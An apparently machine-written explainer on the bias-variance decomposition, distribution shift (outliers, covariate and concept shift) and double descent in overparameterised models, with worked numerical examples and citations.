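# The bias-variance trade-off and how training data shape a model's tolerance of outliers and distribution shift

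## Training data, deployment data and the ways they differ

The bias-variance trade-off is a principle in statistics and machine learning about where prediction errors come from. A model learns from a limited sample of examples, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model. Bias is the error that all those possible models make on average, and variance is the error that comes from their predictions differing from one sample to the next. The rest of the error is noise that no model can remove. Simple models tend to have high bias and low variance, and flexible models the reverse, so reducing one often increases the other.

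The bias-variance trade-off concerns new examples of the same kind as the training examples. In deployment, when people use the model, the data often differ from the training data. A hospital may have older patients, a photograph may be blurred, or doctors may have redefined a diagnosis since the data were collected. How much harm these differences do depends on how many training examples the model had and which ones they were.

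### Models, losses and two kinds of error

A learned model is a function that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, so that its predictions fit a set of n examples. Each example pairs an input with its correct answer, the label y. UBC's lecture notes *Fundamentals of Learning* (2019) use a food allergy as their running example. Each input lists how much egg, milk, fish and other foods a person ate in one day, and the label records whether the person fell sick.

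A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a single prediction is. For a numerical label the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. For a category it can be as crude as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training error is the average loss over the training set:

$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Test error is the loss to expect on a fresh example from the distribution P that produced the data:

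$$E_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody has data for the whole population, so practitioners estimate a model's error on it with a test set, a batch of labelled examples that they keep out of training.

A model's error on its training data can differ greatly from its error on new data. UBC shows this with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that sorts 248 homes into San Francisco or New York using features such as elevation and price. A short tree gets a little over 75% of the homes right. Adding questions raises that figure until the tree sorts all 248 correctly and the training error is zero. But this tree is overfitted, because some of its last questions separate only a handful of homes and there is no reason to expect them to work on the next 217.

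Part of the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data is luck. Someone who guesses on a ten-question test with four options per question has an expected score of 25%. If the same person fills in 100 tests at random and keeps the best one, its expected score is about 62%, but the expected score on the next test is still 25%. Training also keeps the best of many candidates, so the chosen model's training error understates its error on new data in the same way. Luck has less effect on a longer test. With 100 questions, the best of 100 random attempts has an expected score of only about 36%.

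### Why the theory assumes one distribution

Low training error is no evidence that a model will do well on new data unless the new data are related to the training data. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that perfectly distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs. If everyone began calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats" tomorrow, while the photographs stayed the same, the classifier would always be wrong, and the photographs alone would not reveal the change.

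The usual tie is the IID assumption (independent and identically distributed): all examples, old and new, come from the same distribution, and no example influences another. It buys real guarantees. Take a model that someone has fixed before looking at the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives

$$\Pr\big(|E_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{test}}| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

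With 1,000 examples, the chance that a model's training and test errors differ by more than 5 percentage points is at most 1.3%. Choosing the best of k models multiplies this bound by k. For 100 models and 1,000 examples, the bound is 1.35, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, but with 2,000 examples it falls below 1%. The chance of such a gap therefore falls quickly with more data from P.

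Both errors in that inequality refer to the same distribution P, though. If the deployment examples come from another distribution, the inequality still bounds the error on P, but not the error in deployment.

Real data seldom meet the IID assumption exactly. In the allergy example, today's sickness may depend on yesterday's food, and eating habits change over the years. UBC nonetheless treats the assumption as often a good approximation. When the approximation is bad, a test set from the same source as the training set may not reveal the problem.

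### Directions in the data

How a dataset is spread out matters as much as where its centre lies. Imagine a clinic that records two numbers for each patient, the systolic blood pressure in the left arm and in the right. Both average 125. The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean, and here it is 200 for each arm, a typical deviation of about 14. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations, and it is large and positive when they rise and fall together. Arms belonging to the same person do, so say that it is 190:

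$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 190 \\ 190 & 200 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patients form a long thin ellipse when plotted as points. Both readings rise together along its long axis, where the variance is λ₁ = 390. Along its short axis, one arm's reading rises as the other's falls, and the variance is λ₂ = 10. The axes are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ, and the variances are its eigenvalues. Thousands of features give thousands of axes, each with its own variance λ_i.

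Suppose one new patient has a reading of 145 in both arms, and another has 135 in one arm and 115 in the other. The second patient looks more ordinary on either reading alone, since each is only 10 away from the average. However, that patient is about 4.5 typical deviations from the centre along the short axis, while the first is 1.4 from it along the long axis. The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the spread in each direction. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, describes a tool that fits such an ellipse to the bulk of a dataset and scores points by how far outside it they fall.

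A model trained on data from this clinic can learn how health depends on overall blood pressure, because that varies widely among the patients, but it can learn very little about the effect of a difference between the arms. If the model is then used at a vascular clinic, where narrowed arteries make the arms differ, the variance r₂ of the new inputs along the short axis might be 100 instead of 10. How much the predictions worsen depends on how each r_i compares with its λ_i.

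A bigger dataset from the first clinic would probably help little. If the differences between arms follow a bell curve, about one patient in 130,000 there has a difference of 20 or more. A dataset of 10,000 patients will most likely contain no such patient, and a dataset of 100,000 might contain one.

A dataset's size is its number of examples, n, and its structure is how those examples are spread over directions, groups, conditions and rare cases. Its coverage is how well the examples represent the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Coverage is often poor even when n is large. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups, because no training image had a face filling the frame. It also describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so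 the company took its healthy samples from university students. The patients and students were easy to tell apart, but they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. Recruiting ten times as many students would have increased n without making the dataset more useful.

### Four things that go wrong

Terms for data that do not fit are used inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five research fields, including outlier, anomaly and novelty detection, because researchers and practitioners kept confusing them. In a set of horses, *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls an improbable horse an outlier and a zebra an anomaly. In scikit-learn, a strange new observation can also be called an outlier. It is simpler to classify these problems by whether they occur in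 one training example, one deployment input, the mix of inputs, or the rule that connects inputs to labels.

An **outlier** is a training example that does not follow the pattern of the rest. A common example is a mislabelled scan, where the image itself may be normal. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, looked for such cases in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans whose labels derive from radiologists' written reports. They used a language model to assign 18 labels to each of 24,434 reports. These labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, leaving nearly 16,000 disagreements. In a sample of 97 disagreements, radiologists sided with the new label in 72. They judged the labels against the report, not the scan, so the check counts errors in deriving labels from the report but misses errors in the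 report itself.

Some wrong labels are too common to be outliers. For *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists re-read chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, another public collection with labels taken from reports. The radiologists confirmed 1,080 enlarged hearts, of which the collection's labels had marked only 14. In 1,011 of the 1,066 misses, the report did not mention the heart, probably because doctors in acute care write about the problem at hand. A model trained on such labels learns what radiologists mention in their reports, which is closer to concept shift, described below, than to a few stray errors.

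**An anomalous input** is a deployment input unlike the training inputs. It might be a corrupted image, such as a badly exposed X-ray. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues sensibly removed under- and overexposed films before training their own model, but this means the model was never trained on any. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. A good enough model could still tell from a badly exposed X-ray whether the heart is enlarged, but no food category is correct for a selfie, so the classifier should decline to choose one. Many classifiers instead assign such inputs to a familiar category with high confidence.

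**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input feature. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. Any single older patient need not be unusual, and the training set may even have included a few, but their share has changed. According to *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), patient mixes differ in this way between countries and medical centres, partly because each centre selects patients by its own criteria. The vascular clinic with its larger r₂ is also an example of covariate shift.

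**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and label. Until 2017, American guidelines defined high blood pressure as 140/90 or above. That year, a new guideline lowered the threshold to 130/80, so a person at 135/85 was now classed as hypertensive with no change in the body. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Jiao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of adults with the condition rose from 31.9% to 45.6% in one representative US survey sample. A model that had learned the old threshold would now misclassify everyone between the two thresholds.

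A model can do better on one measure and worse on another when the definition of its target changes after training. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored it against three official definitions. The share of encounters with sepsis was 2.9%, 1.2% or 2.0%, depending on the definition, and the model had trained on the one that gives 2.9%. Its ability to rank sepsis cases above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on that definition, 0.85 on another and 0.94 on the third. A score that also penalises false alarms fell from 0.24 to 0.16 and 0.11 on the other two definitions, partly because they count fewer cases.

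"Out-of-distribution" describes data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, which includes both shifts and most anomalous inputs. Butler and colleagues consider combined shifts more common than pure ones in healthcare. Covariate and concept shift are also hard to separate when inputs fall outside the range of the training data. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift can take any value when deployment inputs fall where the training distribution has zero probability. Without training examples there, the original relation between input and label is undefined, so there is nothing to compare the new one with.

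### More data or different data

Collecting more data is the standard remedy for distribution shift, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) treats covariate shift as a lack of training points, which more data can fix where it is possible to get them. Butler and colleagues write that the problem is not a lack of data, since models with large training sets also fail when deployment differs. Much of the disagreement arises because "more data" can mean different things. Adding patients from the same clinic raises n without changing any λ_i, while adding patients from the vascular clinic changes the λ_i.

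A cheaper option than collecting new data is to keep the old data and weight each example by P_deploy(x) / P_train(x). This works only for inputs that the training distribution can produce, because there are no examples to weight where P_train(x) is zero. Weighting also does not help when the labelling rule has changed, because the old labels are out of date.

Each of the four problems might be fixed by more of the same data, by different data, or by neither. Separating bias from variance helps tell which, because more examples from the same source mainly reduce variance, so they help most when variance is the problem.

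## Splitting a model's error into bias, variance and noise

Bias and variance describe a training procedure rather than a single trained model, because they depend on the models that the procedure would produce from different training sets. For squared error, the expected error is exactly the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the noise.

### The derivation

For a fixed input x, let f\*(x) be the average label among all cases with that input. A fresh label is then y = f\*(x) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and has variance σ². At the blood pressure clinic, two patients with identical readings can differ in health, and ε stands for that difference. Let f_D(x) be the prediction of a model trained on dataset D, and let f̄(x) be the average of f_D(x) over all the datasets of size n that the source could produce.

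The quantity to split is the average of (y − f_D)² over both the training set and the fresh label. Adding and subtracting f\* and f̄ changes nothing, but it breaks the error into three pieces:

$$y - f_D = \underbrace{(y - f^*)}_{\varepsilon} + (f^* - \bar f) + (\bar f - f_D)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms, and each cross term averages to zero:

- 2 E[ε (f\* − f̄)] is zero because f\* − f̄ is a constant and ε averages zero.
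- 2 E[(f\* − f̄)(f̄ − f_D)] is zero because f\* − f̄ is a constant and f_D averages f̄ by definition.
- 2 E[ε (f̄ − f_D)] is zero because the noise in a fresh label is independent of the training set, so the average of the product is the product of two averages that are both zero.

Only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_D)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f^* - \bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_D - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

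The last cross term vanishes only if the model did not train on the label. If it did, its prediction has moved towards the label, including the label's noise, and the cross term is usually negative. This is why a model that fits every training label exactly has zero training error, however large its variance.

The noise is irreducible only for a given set of input variables. If the clinic also recorded each patient's age, some of the noise would become predictable. The equation holds at each input separately, and test error is the average of the errors at inputs drawn from P. Under covariate shift, the error at each input stays the same, but the average weights them differently.

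### A worked example

Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 1, and an analyst has n independent readings of it, each with variance 4. The sample average has no bias, and its variance is 4/n. Now multiply that average by a number c between 0 and 1, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The estimate's expected value becomes c, so its squared bias is (1 − c)², and its variance shrinks by a factor of c²:

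$$\text{error}(c) = (1-c)^2 + \frac{4c^2}{n}$$

| Readings n | Multiplier c | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Halving the average halves the error when there are four readings, but makes it more than six times as large when there are 100. The extra readings cut the variance to a twenty-fifth of its previous value but do not change the bias, which comes from halving the average.

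Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best multiplier, c = n/(n + 4), which is 0.5 for four readings and about 0.96 for 100. At n = 100 the best multiplier lowers the error only from 0.04 to 0.038, so shrinking helps little when data are plentiful.

Ridge regularisation, which penalises large parameter values during training, gives the same multiplier. The estimate m that minimises the sum of squared distances to the readings plus a penalty of 4m² is n/(n + 4) times the average.

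However, the best c depends on the true mean, which the analyst does not know. Shrinking towards zero reduces the error only if the true mean is close enough to zero. If the true mean were 3 instead of 1, halving the average of four readings would give a squared bias of 2.25 and an error of 2.5, against 1.0 for the plain average.

None of the errors in the table includes noise, because the target is a fixed number. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a two-part formula for the error in estimating a parameter and adds a noise term for predicting an outcome. Predicting the next reading adds a noise term of 4 to every error in the table. With four readings, the choice is then between errors of 5.0 and 4.5, so halving the estimation error reduces the prediction error by only 10%.

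### The U-shaped curve

In the classical picture, model complexity plays the role of c. As a model becomes more complex, its squared bias falls and its variance rises, so their sum follows a U-shaped curve. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, still draws the curves this way. It adds that a larger dataset may lower the variance curve and shift the range of useful complexity, much as the best c moved from 0.5 to 0.96.

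The decomposition and the U-shaped picture became standard in machine learning largely through Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They argued that a model flexible enough to approximate many different functions is necessarily sensitive to the quirks of its training data, and so "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." They thought the only ways to avoid this were to use a very large training set or to build the right assumptions into the model.

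They tested this on small neural networks, which pass an input through a layer of "hidden" units with adjustable weights. The number of hidden units is the network's width. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify points as above or below a sine curve. They trained each width on 100 separate training sets of 100 points. When the curve fully determined the label, networks with 15 hidden units did best. When they made the labels ambiguous near the curve, networks with one hidden unit did best. Noisier labels favoured the simpler model, as the formula for the shrunken mean would suggest.

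Geman and colleagues' second experiment used 1,200 handwritten digits, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random to make the task harder. They concluded that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units". However, variance fell in their largest networks, which they attributed to incomplete convergence and early stopping. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, pointed out that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of their graph. The largest network had 24 hidden units and 256 input pixels, giving about 6,400 weights for a training set of 200 digits, so it was heavily overparameterised. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance falling together as networks grew wider.

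### An identity and an empirical claim

The decomposition is an algebraic identity that holds for any training procedure under squared error. The trade-off is an empirical claim about how bias and variance change as a model becomes more complex, and it can be false. People often confuse the two. *Mathematics of Data Science*, for example, calls the trade-off itself "a fundamental identity". Neal points out that the decomposition does not imply a trade-off. Bias and variance would have to move in opposite directions if their sum were constant, but it need not be.

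*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) shows that making a model more rigid doesn't always raise its bias, even when the model is simple. A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts by averaging the labels of the k training examples closest to the input, so a small k makes the model flexible and a large k makes it rigid. Curth simulated 100 training examples with five features each and measured the error on new inputs. Between k = 1 and k = 10, the more rigid models had both lower variance and lower bias.

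As k grows, the variance falls because the average of k noisy labels has a variance of σ²/k. The bias can also fall at first, because a new input's single nearest neighbour may lie well off to one side, and averaging several neighbours on different sides can give a result closer to the right value. With a still larger k, the neighbours are too far away and the bias rises again.

The classical pattern did appear when Curth tested the model on the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. Each training input is its own nearest neighbour, so k = 1 has no bias there, and every increase in k adds bias. Curth suggests that the textbook intuition comes from statisticians' long focus on this kind of test. The trade-off still holds in many cases, and Neal lists several, including smoothing splines and decision trees of increasing size.

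### What counts as random

The average prediction f̄ is an average over "all the training sets that could have occurred", and researchers disagree about what may vary. Another sample would have different inputs and different label noise. A neural network also starts from random initial weights, so training it twice on the same data gives two different models. Neal and colleagues let all of these vary. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) keeps the training inputs fixed and varies only the label noise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies the split to language models without retraining them.

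Treating the training inputs as random or as fixed changes the squared bias and the variance, but not their sum. Suppose the right answer at some input is 10, and only two sets of training inputs are possible, A and B. Depending on the label noise, a model trained on A predicts 11 or 13, and a model trained on B predicts 7 or 9. All four outcomes are equally likely. If both the inputs and the label noise are random, the average prediction is 10, so the bias is zero and the variance is (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5. If the inputs are fixed at A, the average prediction is 12, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1. Fixing them at B gives the same two numbers. Fixing the inputs therefore moves 4 units from variance to squared bias and leaves the sum at 5.

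This always happens, and the law of total variance shows why. Let Z be whatever the researcher holds fixed, such as the training inputs or the initial weights, and let f̄_Z be the average prediction for that Z. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_D) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_D \mid Z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_Z(\bar f_Z)$$

A researcher who holds Z fixed, and averages over Z only at the end, reports just the first term on the right as variance. The squared bias in that report is the average of (f\* − f̄_Z)². Adding and subtracting f̄ splits it as before, and the cross term vanishes because f̄_Z averages f̄:

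$$\mathbb{E}_Z\big[(f^* - \bar f_Z)^2\big] = (f^* - \bar f)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Z(\bar f_Z)$$

Holding Z fixed raises the average squared bias by exactly the amount it lowers the average variance. This amount can be zero but never negative, although the bias may be small for a particular Z.

This settles a contradiction in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020). Yang, Yu and colleagues correctly write in their definitions that fixed inputs tend to give a larger bias and a smaller variance, but they write the opposite in their theoretical section. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proves the correct version for a wider family of losses that includes squared error.

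The convention matters when comparing papers. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) analysed a simplified neural network under both conventions. With the training inputs and initial weights held fixed, the bias rose sharply at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit every training example. With everything random, the bias never rose as the network grew wider.

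They also show that splitting the variance into a part from the data and a part from the initial weights can be misleading. Suppose the data and the initial weights are each a coin flip, and the prediction is 1 too high if the coins match and 1 too low if they differ. Averaging over the initial weights leaves no difference between datasets, so all the variance seems to come from the weights, while averaging over the datasets makes it all seem to come from the data. The variance actually comes from the interaction between the two, which averaging over either one removes. In Adlam and Pennington's network, the terms that diverge at the threshold are interactions of this kind.

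### Predicting probabilities

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and their training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Cross-entropy has its own version of the decomposition. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_l p_l \log\frac{p_l}{q_l}$$

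Let p be the true class probabilities at an input and π_D the probabilities from a model trained on D. The average prediction is now an average of logarithms, rescaled by a constant S so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\bar\pi_l = \frac{1}{S}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\log \pi_{D,l}]\big), \qquad S = \sum_l \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\log \pi_{D,l}]\big)$$

The expected cross-entropy then splits into three parts:

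$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_D(y)\big] = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar\pi)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

H(p) is the entropy of the true probabilities, which is zero when the input determines the class. The proof starts by substituting the definition of π̄, which shows that the average of KL(p ‖ π_D) over datasets equals KL(p ‖ π̄) − log S for any p. Setting p = π̄ makes KL(p ‖ π̄) zero, so the variance, which is the average of KL(π̄ ‖ π_D), equals −log S.

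Suppose that an image certainly shows a cat, and that two equally likely models give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives 0.75, not the ordinary average of 0.7. The bias is −log 0.75 = 0.288 and the variance is 0.112. Before rounding, they add up to 0.399, which is the average loss of the two models.

The kind of averaging also matters for an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Gupta and colleagues prove that averaging the models' log-probabilities lowers the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. The usual practice of averaging the probabilities themselves can raise or lower the bias, and in their experiments it lowered it.

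*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof of the decomposition for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and KL divergence. The proof contradicts a remark by Neal and colleagues that cross-entropy has no clean decomposition, though they were right about the plain error rate. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences and relabelled versions of them split cleanly. Heskes concludes that neither the error rate nor absolute error can.

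Scatter among retrained models can reduce the error rate, so it cannot be a separate term that simply adds to the bias. Suppose that 40% of retrained models classify an image correctly and the other 60% all choose the same wrong class. If every model gave the majority's answer, the error rate on that image would rise from 60% to 100%.

### Measuring bias and variance

Nobody can draw fresh training sets at will, but a large dataset can stand in for several smaller ones. Yang, Yu and colleagues split the training data into disjoint parts at random, train a model on each part and compare the models' predictions on test inputs. With two parts, the variance estimate at a test input is half the squared difference between the two predictions:

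$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_1(x) - f_2(x)\big)^2$$

They then subtract the variance estimate from the models' average squared error, which leaves an estimate of the squared bias plus the noise. If the label is 1 and the two models predict 0.7 and 0.5, the variance estimate is 0.02, the average squared error is 0.17 and the remainder is 0.15. One input gives a very rough estimate, so they average over the whole test set and repeat the random split.

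Yang and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They split its 50,000 training images in half and trained networks on each half. They did this three times, so they trained six networks of each size. As a check, they ran the method separately on two portions of the data. The bias estimates differed by 0.6% and the variance estimates by 3%.

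The result describes models trained on 25,000 images rather than the full 50,000, and training on the full set would usually reduce the variance. Splitting the data into more parts gives more models to compare but makes each training set smaller. The remainder includes noise as well as bias, because the true average label f\* is unknown and the observed label is used instead. A badly labelled test set therefore makes a model look more biased than it is.

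Alternatively, the bootstrap keeps the training sets at full size by drawing n examples from the dataset with replacement. Neal and colleagues trained on 50 such samples for each network width. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the samples overlap, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on independent data would.

Gupta and colleagues measured this effect by splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of 1,000 images and training on each part to get reference values for the bias and variance at that training-set size. The bootstrap underestimated the variance and overestimated the bias. Both errors were larger with the common shortcut of retraining on the same images with new initial weights, which follows from the law of total variance because the data are held fixed.

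## What happens when a model has more parameters than training examples

Many neural networks have far more parameters than training examples, fit the training labels almost perfectly and still predict well on new data. In the classical picture, a model flexible enough to fit every training example exactly lies at the far right of the U-shaped curve, where variance should be highest. Linear regression helps explain how such a model can still predict well, because its error has an exact formula.

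### Choosing among exact fits

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of p features, and least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the n training examples. Each example supplies one equation, and each weight is one unknown. With fewer weights than examples, usually no set of weights satisfies every equation, and least squares finds the single best compromise. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, one set of weights usually fits all the labels exactly. With more weights than examples, infinitely many sets fit the labels exactly, so the training data can't determine which is best.

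The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the only training example has two features, both equal to 1, and the label 2. The weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it. Their sums of squares are 4, 34 and 2, and (1, 1) is the minimum-norm solution.

Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training error, arrives at this solution without being explicitly constrained to, provided the weights start at zero. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Each step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of those inputs, and only one exact fit has that form. In the example, every step moves the weights along the line from (0, 0) through (1, 1).

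### The error on each side of the threshold

Suppose that the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². The squares of the true weights add up to 1, so the signal has size 1, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 on top of the noise in the new label. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for any n and p. Leaving out the noise in the new label, it is

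$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & p \le n-2 \\[2ex] \left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & p \ge n+2 \end{cases}$$

and it is infinite for the three values of p in between. The terms with σ² come from noise in the training labels. The term 1 − n/p is signal that the model fails to learn. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Features p | Unlearned signal | Label noise | Error | Error with the best ridge penalty |
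|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.11 | 11.20 | 0.64 |
| 1000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The error rises tenfold between 50 and 90 features and falls back by a similar factor between 110 and 1000.

The model misses part of the signal because its minimum-norm weights are a combination of the 100 training inputs, which span only 100 of the p dimensions. On average, these inputs capture a fraction 100/p of the signal, so with 1000 features the model misses 90% of it.

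This unlearned signal is part bias and part variance. Averaged over all possible training sets, the learned weights are n/p times the true ones, so the squared bias is (1 − n/p)², or 0.81 with 1000 features. The other 0.09 is variance, because different training sets span different dimensions. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed, so they count the whole 0.90 as bias.

Although the error falls a second time, the model with 1000 features still does slightly worse than one that always predicts zero. Hastie and colleagues prove that, at least for large n and p, models of every size past the threshold do worse than always predicting zero when the signal is no larger than the noise.

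A very large model can have lower error than smaller ones that leave out useful features, because the omitted features act as extra noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider a model that uses a random p of 100 features, with 40 examples, a signal of size 1 and noise of variance 0.04. The error is 1.00 with no features, 1.68 with 20, 1.53 with 60 and 0.63 with all 100, which is lower than with any number below the threshold of 40. However, if the most useful features are known and added first, the best model has at most as many features as examples. Large models therefore do better when there are many weakly useful features and no good way to choose among them.

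### Why the error peaks at the threshold

With one example and one feature, the label is y = βx + ε, and least squares estimates the weight as y/x = β + ε/x. If x is 0.01, the error in the estimate is 100 times the noise ε.

The same thing happens with many features. At the blood pressure clinic, the difference between arms varied little from patient to patient, so the data held little information about its effect. Here every direction has the same variance in the population, but a sample can still vary little in some direction by chance. The singular values of the table of training inputs measure how far the sample extends along each of its own axes. Along an axis with singular value s, the noise in the learned weight has variance σ²/s², so one singular value near zero is enough to ruin the predictions.

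For large tables with n examples and p features, the smallest singular value is close to |√n − √p|. With 100 examples, that is about 2.9 at 50 features, 0.5 at both 90 and 110, and 22 at 1000. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) shows that for gradient descent, too, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance controls the error, and that this eigenvalue falls and then rises as features are added.

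To fit the noise in one label without changing the fit to the other examples, the model must use the part of that example's input that is not a linear combination of the other n − 1 inputs. This part lies in the remaining p − n + 1 dimensions. With 100 examples and 110 features, there are 11 such dimensions, so the part is short and the model needs large weights to fit the noise. With 1000 features there are 901, so the part is longer and smaller weights are enough. The reciprocal of the part's squared length averages 1/(p − n − 1), and summing over the n examples gives the exact formula above the threshold, n/(p − n − 1). When p is n or n + 1, only one or two dimensions remain, and the average of the reciprocal is infinite.

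Ridge regularisation keeps the weights small along the thin directions, which removes the peak. In this example the best penalty is p times the sum of squared weights. For large n and p, with γ = p/n, the error under that penalty approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2}-1}{2\gamma}$$

which gives the last column of the table. It rises smoothly towards 1 and stays finite at the threshold, where it is about 0.62. Hastie and colleagues prove that the best ridge penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of features to examples in this setting. The peak therefore belongs to unregularised fitting, and a well-chosen penalty prevents it.

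### The history of double descent

In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again as the model grows. Researchers knew about the peak long before it had a name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces early theory to Opper and colleagues and credits Duin with the first such curves on real data as the number of features grows. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) places Opper's work three decades before the recent wave of interest.

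This wave of research began with *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits. Each network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and must fit all ten for every image, so they expected the threshold at 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked there. They found similar curves for decision trees and boosting, which builds a model from many small trees in sequence.

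They also suggested that people had overlooked the curve because classical statistics usually works with a small, fixed set of features and almost always regularises more flexible models, which hides the peak. Small neural networks are sensitive to their initial weights, which makes their errors too erratic to show a clear curve.

A further reason is that statistical theory had often measured a model's complexity by its number of parameters. *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* (van Erven, 2026) contrasts linear classification, where the number of examples needed grows with the number of parameters, with linear regression, where it depends mainly on a bound on the size of the weights. Minimum-norm solutions fit the regression case, since their weights shrink as features are added. In the example with 100 training examples, the expected sum of squared weights is about 12 with 110 features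 and 0.21 with 1000.

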